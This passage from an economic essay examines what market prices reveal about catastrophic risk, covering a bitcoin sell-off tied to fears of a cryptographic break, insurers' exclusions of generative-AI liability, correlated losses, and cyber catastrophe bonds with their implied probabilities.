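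The size of the fall is a poor guide to the probability of a break. If a break would make bitcoin worthless and nothing else had changed, a 25 percent fall would mean the probability of a break had risen by 25 percentage points. But a break might not wipe out bitcoin's whole value. Geoffrey Kendrick, an analyst at the bank Standard Chartered, estimates that about 2 million coins, about a tenth of all the bitcoins that can ever exist, are in wallets whose public keys are already exposed. Kendrick considers the problem solvable, although bitcoin has no central authority to organise a fix.

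Forced selling made the fall larger. Many traders had bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money, and exchanges close such positions automatically when losses grow too large. Exchanges closed $4.48 billion of these positions in 24 hours, including $3.66 billion of bets that prices would rise. Bitcoin had already been falling for months, and Tangermann puts its total loss since early September at more than 40 percent.

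None of this amounts to a disaster premium. Losing bitcoin's whole value would hurt its owners but reduce most people's consumption very little, so investors would mark the coins down by roughly the expected loss, with little extra discount for risk. If they had feared a general collapse of encrypted payments, bank shares should also have fallen and puts on the whole stock market should have become more expensive.

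### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

An insurance policy specifies the loss it covers, so its price should be easier to interpret than a share price. But many insurers have been trying to avoid AI risk instead of pricing it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors or professional mistakes. Some specialists do sell AI cover. In 2025 Armilla, which is backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that pays if a customer's AI system performs worse than expected.

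Insurers have reason to exclude AI losses even if each one is unlikely, because one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing $1 million. Its expected payout is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than about $20 million in a year. If they all come from the same fault, it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a thousand, which could bankrupt it. We can therefore infer from an exclusion that an insurer fears losses arriving together, but not how likely it thinks they are.

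Cyber insurance could cover an attack carried out with AI. But since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Any price of AI risk inferred from these policies therefore leaves out some of the worst cases.

Catastrophe bonds transfer part of the remaining risk to investors. A trustee keeps the buyers' money in safe assets, and the buyers lose some or all of it if a specified disaster occurs. In January 2023 the insurer Beazley arranged a $45 million bond that would pay Beazley if a single cyber event cost the company more than $300 million. Late that year Axis Capital sold a $75 million bond, Long Walk Re, which covers its losses from a widespread cyber event. The bond offered buyers nearly 10 percent a year on top of the return on the safe assets.

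The trigger for both bonds is the insurer's own loss, so an attack that used AI would count like any other if the underlying policies covered it. If a triggering event would wipe out the Axis bond completely, its price implies a risk-neutral probability of about 9 percent a year. Buyers probably thought the actual probability was much lower, since they also wanted compensation for taking on a new kind of risk with little history and for holding a bond that might be hard to resell.

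These bonds cover events far smaller than a catastrophe. A loss of a few hundred million dollars could wipe out their buyers' investment but barely affect world consumption. The money for the payout is already set aside, unlike with a put option, although a severe cyberattack might still stop it from reaching the insurer.
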